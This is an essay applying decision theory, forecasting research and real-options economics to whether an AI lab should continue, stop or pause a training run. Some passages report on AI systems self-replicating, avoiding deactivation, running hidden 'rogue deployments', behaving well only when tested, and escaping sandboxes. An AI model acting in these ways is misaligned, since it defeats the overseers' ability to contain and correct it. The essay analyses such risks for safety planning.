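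For this case Dietrich and List propose multiplicative pooling, which combines the evidence behind the probabilities. If the leaders began with the same probability and then saw separate evidence, we can write the rule in odds (the probability of the bad case divided by the probability of the good one):

$$o_{\text{group}} = \frac{o_1 \times o_2}{o_{\text{start}}}$$

In the example, a shared starting point of 5% gives a group probability of about 14%, so the laboratory should stop. A shared starting point of 20% gives about 3%, so it should continue. The lower starting point leads to a higher final risk because it changes how strong each person's evidence must have been. A pessimist who went from 5% to 30% must have seen something alarming, while an optimist who went from 5% to 2% saw only mildly reassuring evidence. If both began at 20%, the optimist has the stronger evidence. The rule therefore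 requires the starting point as well as the two current probabilities, and leaders who can remember their starting point could usually just show each other the evidence.

*Support for Geometric Pooling*, by Baccelli and Stewart, gives some further support for logarithmic pooling. Under restrictive conditions, including a shared starting point, the method gives the same result as an ideal in which a decision-maker treats each person's opinion as evidence and updates on it. Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested several methods on real forecasts. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as logarithmic pooling with equal weights, did well, especially when they pushed the result further from 50%. But those questions resolved within months, and the method may not work for a catastrophe that has never happened.

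A laboratory might want to give its head of research more weight on capability and its head of security more weight on safeguards. Dietrich and List warn that if the weights in a linear pool vary from event to event, the group's probabilities may not add up as probabilities should. They later suggest pooling the basic premises first and deriving the conclusion from them. Suppose the optimist sees a 20% chance that the model becomes dangerous and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail if it does, while the pessimist's figures are 60% and 50%. These multiply to the original 2% and 30%. Averaging the premises gives 40% and 30%, which multiply to a 12% chance of the bad case, compared with 16% from averaging the conclusions. Continuing still has a negative expected value, −32, but the leaders can now see that their estimates differ by a factor of five on safeguards and a factor of three on capability.

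### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A laboratory's leaders may all vote the same way for conflicting reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) argues that a unanimous preference of this kind carries no weight. In Mongin's example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. At least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do and would oppose it if it knew, so an international agency should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

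The same thing can happen in the training example if we change one figure. Suppose the pessimist still sees a 30% chance of the bad case but now puts the loss at only 100, because they expect a rival to cause most of the same harm anyway. Continuing is then worth 40 to the pessimist and 78 to the optimist, so both vote to continue. But if we average their probabilities (16%) and their estimates of the loss (550), continuing is worth −4, which favors stopping.

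Mongin describes a general theorem about combining the preferences of people whose beliefs and values both differ. Someone who maximizes expected value and respects every unanimous preference must, under some technical conditions, adopt one person's beliefs or one person's values. Under a stricter version of the unanimity principle, no consistent combination exists. Mongin concludes that we should give up the general principle that unanimous preferences are binding. Laboratory leaders should therefore record their probabilities and their estimates of harm separately before they vote, because the vote won't show where these conflict.

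Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn of black balls and very few white ones, put it back, and keep the result to themselves. Someone asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even or odd. A person who drew white assumes the other drew black, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the questioner can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and their shared answer is wrong, although each answered sensibly.

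A laboratory could make this mistake with two security teams that each check one of two barriers around a model. Each team finds its own barrier broken, assumes that the other probably holds, and reports a 5% chance of escape. Any average of the two estimates is also 5%, even though both barriers are broken and nothing is containing the model. The problem disappears once the teams share their findings, as it does in Mongin's example once the two people hear each other's answers.

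### Looking for an action that everyone's beliefs support

Leaders can also decide without agreeing on a single probability. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for this in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, on the grounds that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and choosing a figure in between would hide how little we know. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, also covers imprecise probabilities, which can keep a range of opinions instead of reducing it to one number.

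The simplest approach is to calculate the value of each action under each leader's beliefs and check whether the same action is best each time. In the original example, it isn't. But the loss of 1,000 is a guess, and the result changes if the leaders decide 10,000 is more realistic.

| | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Value to the optimist (2%) | +78 | −102 |
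| Value after logarithmic pooling (8.6%) | +6 | −764 |
| Value after linear pooling (16%) | −76 | −1,516 |
| Value to the pessimist (30%) | −230 | −2,930 |

With the larger loss, the break-even probability falls to about 1%, which is below even the optimist's estimate. The optimist should therefore vote against continuing, and the choice of averaging rule no longer matters. To change the optimist's vote, the laboratory would need safeguards that cut the risk below 1%.

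The optimist should continue as long as the loss is below 4,900, and the pessimist should stop once it exceeds about 233. Their disagreement about probability affects the choice only when the loss is between those figures. An optimist who is unsure how large the loss would be should use its average, which can be much higher than the most likely figure. If the loss has a 90% chance of being 1,000 and a 10% chance of being 40,000, its average is 4,900, and the optimist has no reason to continue.

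The main objection to this approach is that it gives no answer when the leaders' beliefs favour different actions, which is when a laboratory most needs one. Training then continues unless someone chooses a different default. Defenders can reply that leaders can still use the approach to identify cases where arguing about probabilities is a waste of time. The laboratory can settle the remaining cases by votes and vetoes, or by one of the rules below.

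### Judging each action by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a more decisive rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker keeps a set C of probabilities that seem credible, works out the lowest expected value each action could have under any of them, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{P \in C}\ E_P[u(a)]$$

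Here u(a) is the value of action a's outcome. If the set contains every probability from 2% to 30%, continuing has a minimum expected value of −230 and stopping has a minimum of 0, so the laboratory should stop.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from conditions on a person's preferences, one of which is that the person likes to hedge against unknown odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red and half black than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. A set of probabilities for the unknown urn can explain this preference, but no single probability can.

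Critics object that maxmin lets the most alarmed person decide. In the example, anyone whose probability is above 9.1% can stop the run, however many colleagues disagree, and a large laboratory will always employ someone like that. Defenders reply that C should contain only beliefs the decision-maker finds credible, so a probability must be supported by evidence to be included. This helps, but people can still disagree about whose evidence is good enough.

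Maxmin doesn't always favour stopping, either. The example gives stopping a value of exactly 0, but an executive might fear that stopping would let a reckless rival take the lead. If the expected value of stopping could be as low as −300, maxmin would favour continuing, because the minimum for continuing is higher, at −230.

### Minimizing regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an action does than the best one available, judged by a given set of beliefs. By the optimist's beliefs, continuing is best and stopping has a regret of 78. By the pessimist's beliefs, stopping is best and continuing has a regret of 230. Under this rule, the laboratory should therefore stop.

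Unlike maxmin, this rule accounts for what the laboratory gives up by stopping. It also tends to select compromises. Suppose the leaders could scale the run down so that the gain and the loss shrank in proportion. A run a quarter of the full size would then have the smallest maximum regret, about 58, while maxmin would still select no run. In practice, the risk may not shrink in proportion to the run.

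The usual objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a faster run with a gain of 350 and a loss of 2,500. It is worth 293 to the optimist and −505 to the pessimist. The optimist's regret for stopping is now 293, the value of the faster run, while the maximum regret for the ordinary run is still 230. The faster run's own maximum regret is 505. Minimax regret therefore now favours the ordinary run, although it favoured stopping before the faster run was proposed.

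Defenders reply that regret is about missed opportunities, so it can reasonably depend on which opportunities exist. This defense is less convincing when executives can invent options to influence the result. A laboratory that uses this rule should settle on the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets.

### Searching for a plan that survives many assumptions

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making, described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), for problems in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how the world works. Analysts start with a candidate plan and use a computer to test it under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions that make it fail, redesign the plan to cope with them, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of futures,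 even if it isn't the best in any of them.

In the training example, the analysts would vary the gain and the loss as well as the probability. They would find that continuing has a negative expected value whenever the odds of the bad case exceed the gain divided by the loss. They could then look for a way to continue with a smaller loss. If stricter containment, such as keeping the model off the internet, reduced the gain from 100 to 80 and the loss from 1,000 to 150, continuing would be worth about 75 to the optimist and 11 to the pessimist. It would break even if the probability of the bad case were about 35%. The optimist would give up 3 units compared with the original run, and both leaders could vote to continue.

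This result assumes that containment would limit the loss to 150. If the pessimist doubts that, the leaders still disagree, but about a specific claim they can investigate by trying to break the containment themselves.

Choosing which futures to include implicitly assigns probabilities, since any future left out is treated as impossible. This is especially serious for AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central problem in estimating catastrophic harm is that analysts cannot list the possible catastrophes, partly because people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, which could help a robustness analysis miss fewer of them. Proponents of robust decision making can point out that a single expected-value calculation leaves out the same catastrophes and doesn't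 show how much the answer depends on its assumptions.

I don't expect the computer search to add much to the break-even formula for a choice as simple as the example. The search is more useful when a laboratory has many safeguards to combine, because it can find better options.

### Whether more argument would bring the leaders together

All these rules would matter less if leaders could persuade each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk can do that. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. It asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction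 or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating online and meeting in pairs for video calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

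Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that misunderstanding caused the disagreement, because each side could summarize the other's best arguments well. They point instead to differences in outlook. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups' forecasts were much closer on a longer timescale. The skeptics' median probability of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

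The project also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to resolve "yes" and what their forecast would be if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred their forecasts for a "no". To be consistent, a person's current forecast must equal the average of their possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently expect a greater than 10% chance of later reaching 1%. In the training example, the optimist, who is at 2%, can expect at most a 22% chance of seeing evidence that raises their forecast to the break-even probability.

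The best question for bringing the skeptical and concerned groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and concerned participant.

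Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Some popular topics, such as faster US economic growth or laws requiring tests before deployment, would not have changed the median member's view in either group. Before turning to another benchmark to settle its argument, a laboratory should therefore ask each leader what result would change their vote.

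There are reasons to expect beliefs to shift more in a laboratory than they did among these forecasters. The institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, and asked them about an event decades away, whereas two executives who disagree about the next model may have an answer within months. Scientists who work with their opponents also report more changes of belief than the forecasters showed. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

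One skeptic in the 2023 project argued that the gap should not matter for policy, because a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die "both … easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The same reasoning applies in the example with a loss of 10,000, where people who disagree by a factor of 15 should still make the same choice.

### What later results add

A laboratory might want to give more weight to whichever leader has the better forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, offers some evidence because 38 of its 172 questions have since resolved. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.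 Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

But across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were as worried about long-term risks as the least accurate. A forecaster's good record on benchmarks is therefore a reason to trust their next capability forecast, but hardly their estimate of catastrophe. The tournament does support pooling forecasts in general. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did not clearly beat simply extending the trend.

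There is now more evidence on the crux about autonomous copying. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude from experiments at Anthropic that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge. But METR judged that agents in February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, as Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports. This ability falls short of avoiding deactivation in the wild, but it is much closer than one would expect from the median skeptic's 1%.

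## What waiting is worth: real-options analysis applied to a training run

The rules for combining conflicting forecasts assume that leaders must choose at once between continuing and stopping. If they can pause the run, they can learn more before deciding. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. They study it in real-options analysis, which treats a chance to build a factory or clear a forest like a financial option, the right to buy something later at a set price. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the basic rule that people should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information they expect to gain by waiting.

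### Why irreversible choices make waiting valuable

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in 1974 for the preservation of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it wild for one more period. At the start of the second period, the planner learns whether the land is worth more developed or wild. Because development is permanent, the planner can act on this information only if the land is still wild.

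Analysts often replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and choose the action with the higher average. Fisher admits to having done this too. It undervalues waiting, because a planner who waits can pick the better action in each case. For a laboratory choosing between continuing and stopping, the option value is

$$E[\max(B_c, B_s)] - \max(E[B_c],\, E[B_s])$$

where B_c and B_s are the eventual benefits of continuing and stopping. The first term is the average result if the laboratory learns the truth and then chooses. The second is the result of choosing now, on today's averages. The difference is never negative, and it can be positive even if the laboratory has no dislike of risk.

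In the running example, a perfect, free test would let the laboratory take the gain of 100 in the good case and avoid the loss of 1,000 in the bad one. The test would raise the expected value from 78 to 98 under the optimist's estimate of a 2% risk, so the option value is 20. It would raise the value from 0 to 70 under the pessimist's estimate of 30%. The pessimist has more to gain because, without a test, they would give up a 70% chance of the good case.

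Arrow and Fisher considered an all-or-nothing choice. If a decision-maker can choose how much to invest, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour investing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours investing less in more cases than economists generally recognized, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. It also favours investing less if information is more valuable to people who have kept more freedom to act on it. That condition is plausible for a laboratory that can still stop its training run.

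### How far benefits must exceed costs

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government planning a canal through the Everglades, a wetland in Florida. The government can postpone the canal, but it cannot restore the wetland once it has built the canal. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, which McDonald and Siegel set out to calculate.

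In the simplest version of their model, an investor can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. This value rises and falls randomly, like a share price, in a pattern called geometric Brownian motion. The investor waits until V first reaches a threshold, V*, and then invests. A dollar paid at that moment is worth (V/V*)^b today, where b is a number above 1 that depends on how V moves and how heavily the investor discounts the future. The plan is therefore worth

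$$(V^* - I)\left(\frac{V}{V^*}\right)^{b}$$

A higher threshold increases the profit, V* − I, but the investor has to wait longer for it and may never get it. The plan is worth most when

$$\frac{V^*}{I} = \frac{b}{b-1}$$

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) gives b as

$$b = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

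Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, which measures how much V typically changes in a year. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value, which the investor gives up by waiting. In the textbook case, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%. The terms containing r − δ are then zero, so b is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2), or 2, and the threshold is twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel's published version (1986) also finds that, under reasonable assumptions, it can be right to wait until benefits are double the cost. In this case, investing today in a project worth exactly its cost would earn nothing, but the opportunity to wait is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

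The threshold is sensitive to these assumptions.

| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | b | Required value, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 4% | 10% | 20% | 4.45 | 1.29 |

Higher volatility favours waiting because the investor can benefit if V rises and avoid the loss if it falls. A higher payout rate favours acting sooner. McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose value might suddenly drop to zero, for example because another company launches a better product. A 10% yearly chance of this would lower the threshold in the textbook case from 2 to about 1.46. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to build advanced AI can remove the incentive to wait altogether.

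### Why the formula does not fit a training run

The formula applies only if the investor can observe V and V can never be negative. Here the optimist and the pessimist disagree about the value of continuing today, and the pessimist thinks it is −230. So a laboratory should not conclude from the formula that its next model must be worth twice what it costs.

Some of the formula's assumptions lead it to understate the case for waiting. In the formula, an investor can lose at most the cost of the project, whereas the loss in the running example is ten times the gain and includes harm to outsiders. V also moves smoothly, apart from a possible drop to zero that would hurt an investor who waited too, so investing never causes a sudden disaster.

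Other assumptions in the model overstate the value of waiting. The investor's opportunity never expires, but a laboratory that waits might lose its lead. The investor cannot undo the investment, but a laboratory can stop at the next checkpoint, so starting a run commits it to less than building a canal would. The investor can also reverse a decision to wait. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, that isn't always true of policies, because their costs can be irreversible too. Most importantly, the model assumes that news about V arrives whether or not the investor does anything, but a laboratory that halts training and does nothing else may learn very little.

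Bernanke's comparison still applies, but the laboratory has to make it for a particular pause, based on a particular test and everything that would be lost by waiting.

### Pausing the example run for a test

Suppose a pause costs 10 and gives the laboratory time to test the model. The test raises an alarm in 80% of bad cases and, wrongly, in 10% of good ones. The laboratory stops after an alarm and continues after a clear result. In the good case, it therefore has a 90% chance of keeping the gain of 100. In the bad case, it has a 20% chance of suffering the loss of 1,000. If p is the probability of the bad case, pausing to test is worth

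$$90(1-p) - 200p - 10 = 80 - 290p$$

| | Value to the optimist (2%) | Value to the pessimist (30%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 78 | −230 | 230 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| Pause and test | 74.2 | −7 | 7 |

The optimist would rather continue and the pessimist would rather stop. But pausing is only 3.8 worse than continuing by the optimist's estimate, and only 7 worse than stopping by the pessimist's, so it is easily the best option under minimax regret. Stopping is still the best option under maxmin, but by a margin of only 7.

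The choice between averaging rules no longer matters either, because pausing beats both continuing and stopping under each rule. Pausing is worth about 34 at the linear average of 16% and about 55 at the logarithmic average of 8.6%. It is the best of the three options for any risk estimate between about 2.5% and 27.6%. The two leaders' estimates are just outside that range, one below it and one above.

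A test can settle the dispute only if both leaders would act on its result. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the bad case after an alarm is

$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.1(1-p)}$$

An alarm therefore raises the optimist's estimate from 2% to about 14%, which is above the break-even probability of 9.1%, so the optimist would agree to stop. For a clear result, we replace 0.8 with 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.9. The pessimist's estimate then falls from 30% to about 8.7%, which is below break-even, so the pessimist would agree to continue.

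The pessimist's agreement depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test caught 78% of bad cases instead of 80%, the estimate after a clear result would be about 9.5%, and the pessimist would still want to stop. A pessimist who suspects that the model can recognize tests and behave well during them will doubt the 80% figure. The leaders should agree on how reliable the test is before they see its result.

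Before subtracting the cost of the pause, the test is worth 6.2 to the optimist and 3 to the pessimist. It would be worth about 64 to a colleague whose estimate was exactly 9.1%, because information is most valuable to someone who is undecided. If the laboratory could run the test for less than 3, both leaders would prefer pausing to either alternative. The stricter containment described earlier would still be better for both if it worked as promised, since it would be worth about 75 to the optimist and 11 to the pessimist. The laboratory could use the pause to find out whether it works.

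*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of what people learn while they wait from the net value of waiting. Arrow, Fisher and Henry measured the value of learning, while Dixit and Pindyck measured the net value. In the example, what the optimist learns is worth 6.2, but pausing is still worth 3.8 less to them than continuing. A leader who has shown only that a pause would produce useful information hasn't shown that the pause is worthwhile.

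If the loss is 10,000, the break-even probability is about 1%, and the test is too weak to change the pessimist's decision. A clear result would still leave the pessimist's probability at 8.7%, so they would stop whatever the result and lose 10 by pausing for the test. A clear result also wouldn't justify continuing at either of the averaged probabilities. The optimist would stop without the test and now strongly favours it, because it is worth about 38 to them.

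The test would be worthwhile to the pessimist only if it caught more than 98% of bad cases. The laboratory could instead run up to three tests of the original quality one after another, each with its own pause, and stop at the first alarm. If the tests' errors were independent, this would be worth about 4 to the pessimist. But tests of the same model are likely to miss the same problems, so three results without an alarm would be weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

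### What the extra time is for

If nobody learns or builds anything during a pause, the pause only reduces the payoff. Fisher points out that, in general, an option to postpone has value only because people learn while they wait. Without the test, an optimist who paused and then continued would get 68 instead of 78, and a pessimist who paused and then stopped would get −10 instead of 0.

Amodei dismisses the 2023 pause proposals because researchers could learn so little from the models of the time, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" By September 2026, he considered models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Extra time would also let the public deliberate about how society should use the technology.

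This argument depends on how productive safety research has become, and nobody has measured that. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows why it matters, using a model of a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan expresses the danger as a hazard, the rate at which the catastrophe would occur per month if it had not happened already. Part of the hazard comes from operating the current model and continues during a pause. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model and stops during a pause. Each month of pause reduces the total hazard by about

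$$mA - w$$

where m is the fraction of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from the current model. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

Gan illustrates the formula with a scenario based on judgments from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A month of research removes about 8.3% of later hazard. Pausing for a month at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 72%. Pausing for a year and moving the computing power for capability research into safety research would lower it to 15%.

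In the same scenario, further waiting after about month 16 of the 18 raises the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains that new knowledge could reduce. By the end, just operating the model for another month would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe. A laboratory could avoid much of that risk by taking the model out of service, but Gan's pauses leave it running.

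These figures show what one group's judgments imply, and Gan presents them that way. The estimate of research productivity is especially uncertain because Gan chose it to reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess that a careful regime would lower the risk to about 40%. Gan also notes that AI researchers give much lower chances of catastrophe in surveys, with medians of 5% to 10%. But the formula is useful even without the figures. Anyone proposing a pause should be able to say what research it would make possible and roughly how much of the later danger that research would remove.

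Amodei's argument raises the question of whether to wait for even stronger models before pausing, since they might make safety research more productive. Gan finds that this isn't enough reason to wait on its own. Even when research productivity triples over the scenario, a year-long pause does the most good at the start, because early knowledge protects every later model. If half of that knowledge also becomes obsolete along the way, the best start moves to about month nine, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. Amodei's view that a pause would have been premature in 2023 is easiest to defend if safety research would have achieved almost nothing then.

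A pause can also free computing power for later safety research if the laboratory keeps adding chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. After waiting a year, the laboratory could follow its original schedule for capability research, a year late, with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the difference for safety research. Customers would get improvements later and, if safety research took all the spare capacity, would face an interruption in service.

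### Learning by training

Amodei's argument also complicates the case for pausing. However much researchers can learn from today's models, laboratories had to train them first. Some questions about the next model may likewise be impossible to answer until a laboratory trains it.

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) separates two kinds of uncertainty that have opposite effects on the decision to invest. One is technical uncertainty about how difficult a project will be, which the investor can resolve only by doing the work, not by waiting. Suppose a finished project is worth $2.80. The first phase costs $1, and there is a 50% chance that the project will also need a second phase costing $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, which is more than the project is worth. But the investor can pay for the first phase and abandon the project if it needs the second. This plan has an expected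 value of −$1 + 0.5 × $2.80, or $0.40.

The second kind of uncertainty is about outside conditions, such as prices and regulations, which change even if the investor does nothing. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now earns $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, earns 0.5 × $1.20, or $0.60, on average. Pindyck applies the theory to nuclear power plants in the 1980s, which faced both kinds of uncertainty. Builders did not know how much work a plant would take, and regulators kept changing the requirements.

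A training run involves both technical uncertainty and uncertainty about outside conditions. How much a full-size model will gain from reinforcement learning is largely a technical uncertainty, though experiments on smaller models can resolve part of it. Outside conditions include whether researchers elsewhere will find a better way to detect deception and whether a government will impose new security rules. Two leaders can agree that they know too little and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to pause, because they are thinking of different unknowns.

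Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman worked out when to proceed with a project that reveals its value only as the work goes on. In their model, Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, assume that the benefit arrives only at the end, that each stage costs money and reduces uncertainty, and that the developer can stop at any point. Let μ be the expected final benefit, σ its standard deviation, and C the expected cost of the remaining work. If σ shrinks in proportion to C as the project advances, the developer should proceed when

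$$C \le E[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,]$$

where Y is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side rises with uncertainty, so greater uncertainty makes it worthwhile to continue with a less promising project. Once σ exceeds about 1.25 times C, the next stage can be worth its cost even if the expected final benefit is negative. With a remaining cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the developer should continue as long as the expected benefit is above about −10. Oil companies reason this way when they commission a cheap seismic test of a field that will probably be unprofitable.

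This looks like a strong argument against pausing, but Roberts and Weitzman count only the money spent on each stage. A stage of training can also do harm, especially during reinforcement learning. We can include this in the running example. Suppose the laboratory trains to the next checkpoint instead of pausing, and can run the same test there with no delay. Let s be the chance that, in the bad case, this extra training causes the loss of 1,000 before the test takes place. Ignoring the cost of the computing power, the plan is worth

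$$90 - 290p - 800ps$$

If the extra training is harmless, this plan is worth 84.2 to the optimist and 3 to the pessimist, so both prefer it to continuing outright, stopping or pausing. The pessimist prefers it to stopping only if s is below 1.25%. If s is 5%, the plan is worth −9 to the pessimist, who would rather pause than train to the checkpoint, though stopping is still their first choice. The plan would still be worth over 83 to the optimist.

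The leaders should therefore estimate the danger of the next step separately from that of the finished model. If the step is pretraining a model without tool access, its danger, s, may be tiny, and training is then a low-risk way to learn. If the step is reinforcement learning with internet access, the optimist needs evidence that it is safe before citing Roberts and Weitzman.

### Economic models of when to slow AI

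Economists disagree about the pace of AI partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that adopts a new technology while society gradually learns about its risks. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth makes slower adoption optimal. Faster growth puts more of both the benefits and the damage in the future, so there is more to gain from choosing well once the risks are clearer. Quartz explains the case for caution in terms of switching costs: if AI turns out to be riskier than expected, changing course will be easier before many industries depend on it.

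Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that people learn about harms by using AI rather than by waiting, and generally gets the opposite result. If people can discover harms only by using AI in the real world, faster adoption reveals them sooner and brings the benefits earlier. The argument is stronger if people can reverse adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

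Gans is persuasive about harms like these, which society can notice and correct. But the argument doesn't extend easily to stolen weights or loss of control, where the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Both models also concern adoption, so they are only indirect guides to training. A lab could train a model quickly and release it slowly, or pause training while customers keep using its existing models.

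*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both from scaling it up and from the passage of time. The company decides how far to scale in each period and cannot scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares relatively more about the gains or less about the harms than society does. The paper shows that the regulator gets the best possible worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives.

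The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. In the worst case, the company knows nothing more than the regulator, and no policy can then do better than direct control. If the company knows more, it can still go slower than the cap. It will do so only when it sees enough value in waiting, and because it is keener on the technology than society is, society benefits from that caution too. Among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon partway.

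Koh and Sanguanmoo also model time spent building protections as a chance that a dangerous technology becomes safe while people wait. That chance is lower at larger scales because harms are harder to mitigate. An adaptive speed limit is still best. A laboratory's board could use the same design for its own researchers, with a pause as a period in which the cap on scale does not rise. Scale is difficult to measure, however, because it must be a single number that the regulator can observe and enforce, and log-perplexity, an obvious candidate, misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

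Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a situation much like the running example, in which people disagree about the risk and a test could reduce the uncertainty. They find that taxing developers for expected harm does not produce the best outcome, because developers' beliefs differ and the regulator cannot observe them. In their solution, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a restricted environment. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. This works only if the sandbox contains the system. Laboratories can no longer assume that it will, because in 2026 agents acted on the internet from inside test environments.

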